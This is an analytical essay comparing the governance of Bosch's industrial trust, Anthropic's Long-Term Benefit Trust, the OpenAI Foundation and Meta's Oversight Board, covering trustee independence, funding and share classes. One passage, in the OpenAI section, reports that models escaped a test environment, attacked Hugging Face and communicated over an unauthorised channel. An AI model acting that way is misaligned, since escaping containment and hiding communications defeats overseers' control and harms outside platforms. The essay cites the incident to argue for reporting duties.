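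The argument for appointing former executives is that they understand the company. Bosch makes thousands of products, and an outsider might need years to learn why one factory is losing money and another is only having a bad year. Managers can easily mislead such an outsider. A former deputy chief executive knows which figures to ask for and which excuses to doubt. This knowledge is especially important at Bosch because the trust has too little income to hire its own analysts.

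The objection to insiders is that they end up judging their own work. Suppose a deputy chief executive promotes an engineer to run a division and later becomes head of the trust. Five years later the division is losing money, and the supervisory board has to decide whether to replace the engineer. The head of the trust probably knows more about the division than anyone else on the board, but replacing the engineer would mean admitting to a bad choice. The same problem arises in choosing successors. Before Fischer became chief executive, several of the supervisors who had to approve him were already his fellow partners in the trust.

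If Bosch's purchase of the Johnson Controls and Hitachi heating business goes badly, the trust will have to decide whether to keep the supervisors who approved it. Six of the trust's ten partners are supervisors themselves. If each partner has one vote and only Guzzella and Birken want a change, they would have to persuade four of the other eight to reach a majority.

Knowledge of the company justifies giving seats to one or two former managers, but it is a poor reason to include the serving chief executive. The partners could question him at every meeting without giving him a vote on who supervises him.

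### A trustee who joined the company

Anthropic's trust had no such insiders in October 2026. According to Kahn, its four members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. None worked for Anthropic or sat on its board. The fifth seat had been empty since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August.

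Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026. He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and planned to move to Stanford University in July (Anthropic, 2026). On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer. He answers to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder who is Anthropic's president and one of its directors (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He had been a trustee for a little over six months. Anthropic announced his departure from the trust and his new job together, so there was no visible waiting period.

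Two earlier trustees left for reasons that seem to reflect better on the trust's independence. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano resigned in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay about the trust, mentions both departures. Like Bosch's trust, which parted with Chrzanowski over his job at Schwarz, Anthropic's seems quicker to act on conflicts of interest involving other organisations than on trustees' closeness to the company.

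A trustee without shares may still lose money by opposing the company if a job there is a realistic prospect. Let J be how much more that job is worth to the trustee than the best alternative, and let d be how far opposition reduces the chance of an offer. The expected cost of opposing the company is then

d·J

Suppose an executive job at the company is worth an extra $5 million to a trustee over several years, and opposing the company cuts the chance of an offer from 10% to 4%. Opposition then costs the trustee $300,000 on average. A trustee who owned $3.75 million of stock would lose the same amount if the price fell by 8%. If the company pays its executives partly in shares, the job is also worth more when the company is, so the trustee's expected pay still depends partly on the company's valuation. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says Anthropic designed the trust to insulate its members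 from "financial interest in Anthropic". Banning share ownership doesn't achieve this if a trustee can become an executive with no waiting period.

The numbers would vary widely from person to person. Bernanke, a retired central banker in his seventies, probably has little interest in a new executive career. A company may also want a trustee for reasons unrelated to their voting record. Cuéllar's experience as a California Supreme Court justice and in three presidential administrations, together with Anthropic's serious dispute with the US government, is enough to explain his appointment. A reputation for independence might even make someone more attractive for such a job, in which case d could be close to zero or negative.

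When a company hires one of its trustees, it can also weaken the trust that person leaves behind. The new executive knows how the remaining trustees think and which arguments persuade them, and those trustees have to oversee a former colleague. A company could even get rid of its most stubborn trustee by making a generous job offer. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, but a rule for trustees should assume that some future management might.

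Anthropic cannot fill the empty seat itself, because the remaining trustees choose the successor, though they must consult the company. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in early October that the trust agreement was not public and might contain further rules on selection. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) likewise calls the trust opaque. If the agreement required trustees to wait before joining the company, the rule either did not cover Cuéllar or was waived.

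### OpenAI's shared directors

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, whose members the Foundation appoints and can replace. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all of them would also join the company's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends company board meetings without a vote.

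OpenAI's reason for this overlap, unlike Bosch's, was "to avoid fragmented governance". Two boards with different members could give the managers contradictory instructions. But the Foundation is useful as an overseer only if it can disagree with the company's board, and directors who sit on both boards will seldom overrule their own decisions.

OpenAI also promised that within a year a second Foundation director would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which had criticised the restructuring, complained that this had not happened after ten months. The Foundation had instead added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Vince is chief executive of the bank BNY, where he has accelerated investment in AI (OpenAI Foundation).

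Later that month, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, to its own board only.

| Date | Foundation directors | Also company directors | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

This met the deadline with about seven weeks to spare, and the Foundation now has a second director without a vote on the company's board. But the promise was that an existing director would give up a company seat. If one of the original seven had done so and nothing else had changed, the number of directors with votes on both boards would have fallen from seven to six, but it rose to nine. Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four of those nine to win a vote among all eleven Foundation directors.

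Christiano is not an obvious ally of management. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Directors, most of whom sit on both boards, can evidently choose a colleague who thinks the company has to do better.

Some evidence also suggests that the safety committee acts independently. Not For Private Gain cites court testimony in which Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The circumstances are not public, so it is hard to know how much the delays cost the company.

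Nine directors sit on both boards, so the Foundation should at least know what is happening inside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Software agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel since May. It is not publicly known whether the safety committee heard about these earlier problems. If it did not, a duty to report such incidents was needed in addition to the shared directors.

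Shared directors do less harm on safety than they might on other matters, because the restructuring agreements require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. On paper, a shared director has the same duty in both roles for these decisions. The agreements also require annual training on what directors owe each board, but training cannot make people impartial about their own decisions.

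### Rules against overlap

Three possible rules would affect the three bodies very differently. The one-quarter limit in the second row follows the pattern at the most profitable Danish companies.

| Rule | Bosch's trust, spring 2026 | Anthropic's trust, 2026 | OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives must wait three years before joining | excludes Hartung and Fischer; would have delayed Asenkerschbaumer until 2025 | no effect | excludes Altman |
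| People on the company's boards hold at most a quarter of the seats | two seats instead of eight | no effect | two seats instead of nine |
| The company may not hire members for two years after they leave | no known effect | keeps Cuéllar out until August 2028 | no known effect |

A waiting period lets former managers bring their knowledge to the control body after responsibility for their decisions has passed to others. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI but left in 2021, would meet this requirement. Three years may be too short for a company like Bosch, where it can take a decade to tell whether a large factory or acquisition has succeeded.

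A waiting period before members of the control body can join the company reduces J, the value to them of a job there. In August 2026, Anthropic wanted someone to deal with governments and could hardly have kept the post open for two years, so a two-year wait would have made the job very little temptation. The rule would also put off some good candidates for the control body, particularly younger AI researchers, who have few other places to work on the most advanced models.

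The one-quarter limit on shared members would change the most at Bosch and OpenAI. It would still allow a few shared members, but they couldn't outvote everyone else. Triodos's trust office proposed a stricter rule for its board, a ban on former employees. That would protect independence but exclude people who know the bank from the inside.

Members who serve a single long term don't have to please anyone to be reappointed, whereas Anthropic's trustees face reappointment every year. But a member whose term ends on a known date also has to think about the next job. Fixed terms therefore work much better when combined with a ban on joining the company afterwards.

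Any group that selects its own members tends to choose people like itself. One way to address this is to let outsiders nominate some of them. At Zeiss, outside bodies propose two of the three people who vote the shares. An AI company could similarly let a national academy of sciences fill two of five seats. But the academy might pick people who know little about business, and political nominators have a poor record at Italian banks.

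All these rules make seats harder to fill, and an empty seat can shift power to management. One of the four Anthropic board seats that the trust fills became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to loops. That left six directors, three of them chosen by the trust, and the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. A trust with strict membership rules therefore needs a deadline for filling vacancies and someone outside the trust who can enforce it.

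OpenAI had to have a second Foundation-only director by a set date because the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on a deadline. No authority can impose a similar rule on the partners of Bosch's industrial trust.

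## Who pays for and staffs the control body

Strict membership rules can keep managers off the body that oversees their company, but the body's members still need an income, staff, lawyers and technical advice. A company that provides these has some influence even over a body that owns no shares. Even without any threat from the company, members who get all their figures from its analysts will tend to see problems the way those analysts do.

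### Bosch's trust on €29,000 a year

Bosch's industrial trust receives perhaps €29,000 a year in dividends, and its limited partners had paid in €48,000 by 2011. That isn't enough to employ permanent staff, so either the partners do most of the work themselves or somebody else pays for help. Figures for the partners' pay, and for any costs that Bosch covers, are hard to find. Bosch's *Geschäftsbericht 2024*, the German edition of its annual report, introduces the trust on the same page as an international advisory board.

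Bosch probably pays most of the partners for their work as executives or supervisors. For an executive, any fee from the trust would hardly matter next to the salary.

The trust also seems to use Bosch's staff, at least for publicity. Bosch's press office announced the changes of partners in 2025 and 2026, and named the same Bosch employee as the contact each time. This is harmless in itself, but it would matter more if Bosch employees also prepared the papers the partners use to decide whether to keep a supervisor. Given the trust's own income, it is hard to see who else would prepare them.

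This cheap arrangement may be enough for Bosch, because the trust mainly chooses supervisors and leaves the detailed work to them. An overseer that has to judge whether an AI company's new model is dangerous would need more help.

### What Anthropic's trustees can ask for

Several of Anthropic's trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere, such as running a charity or a think tank. If five trustees each gave the trust two days a month, they would work 120 days a year in total, about half of one full-time job. They would depend heavily on whoever did their research.

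Anthropic pays trustees only for their time and service, but a trustee could still worry about losing the fee if the company were free to cut it. Readers can check the trust agreement for terms that allow this. The agreement was secret until Anthropic filed it with its IPO prospectus on 26 October 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The trust had no duty to publish anything, as loops pointed out shortly before the filing.

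According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic can refuse clearly unreasonable expenses and withhold confidential customer information when the trustees request resources or information. Suppose the trustees want to spend $1.5 million on three outside researchers to test a new model for six months. Anthropic could hardly call this clearly unreasonable, but the trustees would have to ask for the money and explain its purpose, so the company would learn of the inquiry before it began. Trustees with their own budget could hire the researchers first and tell the company when they needed access to the model.

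The same problem arises with lawyers. Morley and colleagues designed the trust as outside counsel for Anthropic. Two of them are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which also appears on the cover of Anthropic's prospectus. A firm that advises the company could not easily represent the trustees against it, so in a dispute the trustees would need another firm and might have to ask the company to pay for it. The trust agreement allows the company to take the trustees to court, and the company would have no such difficulty finding and paying for lawyers.

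If the company keeps the trustees short of money, they can use their power to elect and remove a majority of its directors. But dismissing directors is an extreme response to a refused request for $1.5 million, and trustees who want a good working relationship with the company may drop the request instead.

Near the end of its own public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) also publishes two pages of the trustees' commentary on the company's progress. Trustees with their own staff and website could publish criticism whenever they liked.

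### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has tried paying an overseer in advance. Its Oversight Board reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual cases but only has to respond publicly to its policy recommendations. Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who first proposed the board to Facebook, later helped design Anthropic's trust.

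Meta funds the Oversight Board through a separate trust. According to the board, Meta's contributions are irrevocable, and the trust can spend them only on funding, managing and overseeing the board. If Meta disliked a ruling, it therefore couldn't take back or redirect money already in the trust.

Meta announced a first contribution of $130 million for its Oversight Board in 2019. It added $150 million in July 2022, a three-year commitment according to Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022). Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that Meta promised at least $30 million a year for another three years in 2024. In May 2026 it paid another $13 million, according to heise online's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*.

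| Date | Commitment | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | no fixed period |
| July 2022 | $150 million for three years | $50 million |
| 2024 | at least $30 million a year for three years | at least $30 million |
| May 2026 | $13 million, to keep the board running through 2028 | not comparable |

The guaranteed amount fell by 40% between the second and third commitments. If the 2024 promise covers 2025 to 2027, the $13 million may be most of the new money for 2028. That amount would last about five months at $30 million a year.

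Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* is bleaker than the official announcements. According to its sources, Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members it might stop paying after that. Staff expected another round of layoffs. Meta and the board were negotiating a compromise, and one option was for the trust to set up a new body to do similar work for other technology companies.

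When Meta's additional funding arrived on 28 May, the Oversight Board's co-chair, Carozza, welcomed it and thanked Meta for its leadership in supporting an independent overseer (*Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). Such thanks are ordinary courtesy towards a funder, but a body with permanent funding would have had no reason to offer them.

There is little sign that Meta's funding kept the board from criticising it. In May 2022, when Meta withdrew a request for advice on content about Russia's war in Ukraine, the board called the decision "disappointing", and Meta still committed the $150 million two months later. In 2025 the board criticised Meta's changes to fact-checking, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*. Annual funding had fallen from $50 million to $30 million before that criticism, so the reduction can't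 have been a punishment for it. Platformer attributes the later cuts to shifting priorities and budget pressure while Meta was saving money for AI infrastructure. A company can therefore weaken its overseer because it needs the money elsewhere, even when the two are not in dispute.

Meta also influences how much work its Oversight Board has. Platformer's sources said that the company had recently referred fewer cases and policy questions to it. Funding the board through a trust can't prevent this. An AI company's overseer could likewise be well funded and still learn about a dangerous model too late if it has no right to the information.

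Meta's four funding commitments to the Oversight Board total at least $383 million. If Meta had put that sum in a permanent endowment and the board spent 4% of it each year, the board would have about $15 million a year indefinitely. It would have had to start much smaller, but it would not now be negotiating over its survival.

### Who can cut the money, and when

The four main ways to fund a control body leave different people able to cut its budget.

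| Source of money | Who can cut it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Annual company budget | managers and directors | every year, or sooner |
| Fixed fee in the company's charter | whoever can change the charter | whenever they have the votes |
| Endowment in diversified assets | nobody, though markets can fall | at no set time |
| Outside donors | each donor | when a grant ends |

An annual budget is the easiest way of funding the overseer to set up, but it offers the weakest protection. If the overseer orders a delay in October and the managers draw up next year's budget in November, everyone on the overseer's staff can see that the managers might cut its funding in response. The managers can do this without mentioning the delay, by saying that other departments are making savings too.

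A fee written into the charter is safer, since the company owes it regardless of what the overseer decides. The fee must rise with inflation. After ten years of 3% inflation, a fixed $12 million would buy only what $8.9 million buys today. The fee should not rise with the company's revenue or market value, because the overseer would then lose money by holding back a profitable product. Even a well-drafted fee gives the overseer an interest in the company's survival, since a bankrupt company might stop paying.

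An endowment removes the control body's financial interest in the company as long as the money is invested elsewhere. For an AI company's control body, a broad stock market fund may not be diversified enough, because chip makers and other companies that depend on AI make up a large share of it. A discovery that made AI look much more dangerous could lower the value of both the fund and the company. Government bonds and shares in unrelated industries would reduce this risk.

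Outside donors would free the overseer from depending on the company for money, but the overseer would then have to please the donors. One might want faster medical research and another a complete halt to AI development. If a donor had made a fortune from AI shares, the company's valuation would again influence the overseer indirectly. Donors also lose interest in causes and stop giving, usually without consulting the people who depend on them.

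Several companies could share the cost of an overseer, so that no single one could close it down. The amended trust agreement published by the Oversight Board (2023) allows other companies to pay into the trust if they state that they intend to follow the board's decisions in individual cases. But Platformer's sources still described work for other platforms as a possibility in 2026, so the clause doesn't seem to have made the board much less dependent on Meta.

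Meta's funding method falls between an annual budget and an endowment. The overseer is safe from cuts just after a payment, but less so as the money runs out. A company could reduce this risk by renewing early, for instance by adding a fifth year's money whenever the fund had only four years' left. The overseer would then always have at least four years' notice of a cut.

### The cost of five members and fifteen staff

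The rough budget below shows how much money an independent overseer of an AI company might need. The figures are assumptions, and pay includes benefits and taxes.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Five part-time members at $200,000 | $1.0 million |
| Six AI researchers at $700,000 | $4.2 million |
| Three lawyers at $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| Six other staff at $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| Outside lawyers and experts | $2.0 million |
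| Computing power for its own tests | $1.5 million |
| Office, travel and insurance | $0.9 million |
| Total | $12.0 million |

The overseer would need an endowment of $300 million to cover a yearly budget of $12 million with a 4% draw. The endowment would keep its value if its investments earned 4% a year after inflation. If a fall in the markets cut its value by 30%, to $210 million, a 4% draw would provide only $8.4 million. The overseer should therefore keep a year or two of spending in cash so that it doesn't have to lay off researchers in a crisis.

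The researchers' pay is the most uncertain item because leading AI companies compete fiercely to hire them. If each researcher cost $2 million, the yearly budget would rise to $19.8 million and the endowment to $495 million. Some would accept less for the sake of the work but, like a trustee, they might hope to join the company later. A ban on members moving to the company should therefore cover staff too, although this would make hiring even harder.

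A $300 million endowment would be a small expense for a large AI company. It is about 0.03% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026, according to Kahn. At that valuation, the 5% of shares promised to the Public Benefit Fund would be worth about $48 billion, so less than 1% of them would pay for the endowment. The overseer would have to sell those shares at once, because keeping them would restore the financial dependence on Anthropic that the endowment was meant to remove. Bosch, by contrast, paid a total dividend of roughly $300 million for 2025.

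The main objection to an endowment is that it protects bad overseers as well as good ones. Members whose funding nobody can cut might stop doing the work, hire their friends or raise their own fees. A cap on fees in the charter and a yearly outside audit would deal with the hiring and the fees. Somebody outside the company needs the power to dismiss members who stop doing the work. Dismissal is a better remedy than cutting the budget, which would punish the staff for the members' failings and would be just as easy to use against an overseer that was doing its job.

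With an endowment, Anthropic's trustees could choose and pay their own experts, and would need to ask the company mainly for access. Six researchers with $1.5 million of computing power could run their own tests, but only the company can let them examine a model before its release.

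## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust compared with Bosch's industrial trust

If Anthropic's trustees had their own budget, they could hire whoever they liked, but their power over the company would still come from a single share. The share's powers are set out in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock, which began trading on 19 November 2026. Bosch's industrial trust casts 93% of the votes on every matter put to Bosch's shareholders, whereas Anthropic's trust elects most of the board but has no vote on most shareholder matters.

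### Five classes of stock

The table is based on the prospectus and Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. "General votes" are votes on matters put to stockholders as a whole.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public investors, co-founders | one per share, at most 49.9% of general votes in total | yes |
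| N | business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, unless the law requires one | same as Class A |
| F (one share) | a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | none |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | certain limited matters | none |
| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes a majority of directors | none |

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust whose Class T share lets it choose four of the company's seven directors. The other three are elected by a general vote, which the founders control through Class F shares. Together, the trust and the founders can elect the whole board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Public investors own Class A shares and, according to the prospectus, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

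Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the votes. According to Lichtenberg, a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes. The founders have each pledged to donate 80%, which they can do while keeping control.

If most of the founders cannot agree, Class F is voted in the same proportions as Class A. For example, if public and other Class A holders favour a proposal by 60% to 40%, the founders' votes split the same way and the proposal passes with 60%. A deadlock therefore lets the other investors decide. Class F ends when fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days.

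Rijo found in the exhibits to the prospectus that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a rival. The same exhibits include irrevocable proxies under which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities. Reinhard Mohn similarly voted the Bertelsmann charity's shares between 1993 and 1999. The proxies make little difference while the founders have Class F shares, but could matter once Class F ends.

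### How the trust could delay a model

If Anthropic planned to release a new model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, they could not forbid the release themselves. Popular AI reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but it can do so only through its directors.

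The trustees would first have to hear about the danger in time. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required the company to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. Releasing a model to customers may not count as such a transfer. The trustees may learn of a release anyway. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety.

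The next step would be to persuade the directors. The four chosen by the trust can outvote the other three if they all want a delay, but if one of them disagrees, the delay loses by four votes to three. The trust could then remove that director and elect another, but with only three weeks left it would need to find somebody willing to join at once and able to understand the evidence quickly.

Even a new director would not have to follow the trustees' wishes, because directors have their own legal duty to balance profit with the public interest. The trustees can choose directors who are likely to agree with them, but they cannot vote on the directors' behalf. Bosch's trust has a stronger legal position because it could give Bosch's managers binding instructions.

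It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision to release a model. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board on this. A board can normally overrule the executives it appoints, so a determined majority could still do so without an explicit requirement. But the trust's four directors cannot vote on a release that never reaches the board.

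The trust could more easily prevent a sale of the company. Under Delaware law, a merger normally needs the board's approval before the stockholders vote on it. The trust's directors could refuse to approve the merger, and if they approved it, the founders could still vote it down. A bidder would therefore need the support of both groups, just as a bidder for Bosch would need the support of both the charity and the industrial trust.

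The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust controls most of the seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. Nominating committees usually find and vet board candidates. If Anthropic's does this for the trust's seats, Amodei helps decide which candidates the trustees consider.

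### Who can overrule the trustees

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the fear that stockholders could cancel the trust. It quotes a clause that lets the company, and groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, enforce the trust agreement. This clause is less worrying than it sounds, because a purpose trust needs somebody to enforce it. Enforcing the agreement means making the trustees obey its terms, and a decision can be unpopular without breaking those terms.

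However, the clause favours stockholders. They can sue the trustees over a delay they think was reckless, but the clause gives members of the public no right to sue if they think the trustees allowed the release of a dangerous model.

The power to change the trust is more serious. In early October, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let stockholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of stock agreed. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

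Morley and colleagues described the supermajority rules in general terms. Until November 2025, the rules required either 75% of the votes, excluding some kinds of stock, or majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. Some accounts give 85% as the threshold since then, but this figure is unconfirmed for the company as it now stands, and its meaning would depend on which votes count.

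If an 85% rule included Class F, the founders would have 50.1% of the votes and need another 34.9 percentage points to make the change, or about 70% of the Class A votes. They could also protect the trust from every other investor, because nobody could reach 85% without them. If the rule excluded Class F, the change would need 85% of the Class A votes, and the founders could not rely on Class F to protect the trust.

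Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which suggests a different route, through the employees' Class E votes. A rule based on those votes would make the trust vulnerable to the people whose work it oversees, rather than to investors who want a higher share price, as a rule based on Class A does.

The trust agreement and the founders' agreement are now public as exhibits to the prospectus, which meets much of loops's demand for openness. loops had also asked for a separate voting agreement that binds the trust in some way. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes a stockholders' agreement but no voting agreement under that name, so either the stockholders' agreement replaced the voting agreement or the voting agreement remains private. To judge whether the trust works, outsiders would also need to know what the trustees have advised, how they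 voted among themselves and whether they have ever objected to a release, none of which is public.

### What the trust has done so far

All the known decisions of Anthropic's trust are board appointments. Morley and colleagues explained in 2023 that the trust was designed to appoint one of five directors at first and gain a majority in stages. According to an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, it was due to reach that majority, three of five, in November 2024.

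The trust reached a majority later than that. According to loops, its directors in October 2026 were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug maker Novartis. Narasimhan joined in April 2026. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, probably because of a conflict of interest. The trust therefore seems to have had all four of its seats filled for only about a month before a vacancy ended its majority.

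The Long-Term Benefit Trust's majority on Anthropic's board is only one seat, so a single resignation ended it, and the trustees had still not filled the seat five months later. A vacancy therefore matters more than it would at Bosch, where the trust holds 93% of the votes.

The trust's directors hold important posts. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee and that Hastings is the lead independent director. Narasimhan has spent years getting drugs through clinical trials, so he knows how a company can delay a promising product until it has better evidence. But there is no publicly known case in which the trust removed a director or its directors held back a model against the managers' wishes.

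This record has several possible explanations. Anthropic's managers may have been careful enough that the trustees never needed to intervene, or the trustees may have changed decisions through private advice. The trustees may also have been too weak or too trusting to object. Bosch's trust is just as hard to judge, because nobody outside knows whether it has ever instructed the managers. But Bosch publishes its dividend every year, so outsiders can see how the people in control have treated the charity.

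### A fund that belongs to the company

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which at first sight resembles the charitable half of Bosch's two-part structure. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% more for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The money could go to established charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs because of AI. The company rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations.

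The prospectus followed eight days later. By then Anthropic had put 846.8 million Class N shares into the fund, Lichtenberg reports. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL said investors expected, 5% of the company would be worth $75 billion. Like Bosch's charity, the fund holds shares that carry no general votes, so it cannot use them to influence the company.

The two are otherwise mostly different, because Anthropic's fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, while Bosch's charity is a separate legal person. If Bosch wanted back the 94% of its capital that the charity holds, it would have to buy the shares from an owner that could refuse. Anthropic's fund has no such outside owner, so Anthropic in effect still holds the stock until it gives shares or money away.

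Anthropic chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving, which an American charity's legal status would make harder. This flexibility is an advantage if nobody yet knows what help people will need, but a future board could also be slow to spend the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted three days after the announcement that the company had not said who would oversee the fund or who would receive its support.

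Anthropic also says roughly 20% of its shares will be dedicated to the public good. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) explains that the figure combines the fund's 5%, the founders' pledges and a programme in which the company matches shares pledged by employees. About half the employees take part. Even if everyone keeps their pledges, around 80% of the company's value will belong to people and businesses that want a return. At Bosch, the charity alone owns about 94% of the capital.

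Bosch's charity relies on a dividend that the company has kept steady even in loss-making years. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to pay no dividends, so the fund could raise money only by selling shares, and the amount it could give away would depend directly on the share price.

The bonus shares make this dependence stronger. Suppose the company's value rises by half from a baseline of $1.5 trillion, to $2.25 trillion. If the board adds the extra 2%, the fund's stake grows from 5% to 7% and more than doubles in value, from $75 billion to $157.5 billion. Just below the threshold, the stake would be worth only about $112 billion, so a small fall in the company's value at that point could cost the fund $45 billion.

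This would be a dangerous incentive for an overseer. The trust would not face it, because the fund's shares carry no power over releases and the trustees have no part in the fund's money. The board would, because its directors would decide whether to add the extra shares and also control the fund through the company, unless Anthropic gives it independent managers. The same seven people could therefore be weighing the risk of releasing a dangerous model against tens of billions of dollars for displaced workers. Bosch keeps these decisions further apart, since only two members of its supervisory board also help govern the charity.

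### The two trusts side by side

| | Bosch's industrial trust | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Economic stake | 0.01% | none |
| Share of votes | 93% of all votes | no general votes; elects four of seven directors |
| Matters it decides | half the supervisory board, with the tie-breaking chair; changes to the articles; binding instructions, if it chooses | who fills its board seats; otherwise it can only advise |
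| Who chooses its members | the existing partners | the existing trustees, after consulting the company |
| How members can lose their seats | no outside authority supervises them | one-year terms; the company and large stockholders can go to court |
| Who can override it | nobody; the family has only 7% of the votes | founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
| Charitable holder | a separate charity with 94% of the capital | a company-owned fund with about 5% |
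| Outside investors | bondholders, but no outside shareholders | public shareholders, Amazon, Google and others |

The industrial trust controls Bosch more completely than the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls Anthropic, but it has less reason to use that control against the company. Its task is to keep Bosch in business and independent, and most of its partners are Bosch executives or supervisory board members. Anthropic's trustees come from outside the company and have a duty to the public, but they share power with the founders who run it.

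Those founders' ownership stake is the largest difference from Bosch. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares in addition to their Class F shares. If 846.8 million shares are 5% of the company, each founder owns about 1.4% of it and the seven together own about 10%. A $100 billion fall in Anthropic's value would cost them roughly $10 billion, or $2 billion after they donate the promised 80%.

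Anthropic's arrangement therefore combines features of two German ones. The trust resembles Bosch's in that the people who run it gain nothing from the company's profits. The founders' voting company is closer to the one at Bertelsmann, where members of the Mohn family own 19.1% of the capital and also help to cast votes that carry no dividends. The founders have a lot of money at stake, although Anthropic may be right to call them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" in its prospectus.

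### Directors' shares, investors' money and the founders' votes

The trustees own no stock and have no grants to fund, so the trust does well on the most direct channels of valuation dependence. The last three of the seven channels, which work through other people, could still create this dependence.

The fifth channel is the wealth of the directors. Anthropic promises that its trustees are financially disinterested, but it does not promise this of the directors they elect. The trust could close much of this gap by electing only directors who agree to own no Anthropic stock, though it would then have to find another way to pay them well.

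Dario and Daniela Amodei, who sit on the board, would lose money if a delay lowered the share price. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, each one's 240 million shares are worth about $21 billion. An 8% fall would cost each of them $1.7 billion on paper, or about $340 million on the fifth of the shares that they intend to keep. The trust's directors can outvote them, but the Amodeis know more about the company than anyone the trust is likely to appoint, and the other directors will often have to rely on the Amodeis' account of what a delay would do.

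The need for outside capital, the sixth channel, has grown since Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts them at $895.4 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Revenue has been growing rapidly, and Anthropic can expect to pay for most of the commitments from future sales, but a long delay would reduce those sales.

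Some of Anthropic's financing contracts explicitly link funding to revenue. According to Rijo's earlier article on the exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the trust's directors held back a model for six months and Anthropic missed a target as a result, the company could lose part of Google's money while also earning less. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the public version of the contract, so outsiders can't work out how long it could delay a model without missing one.

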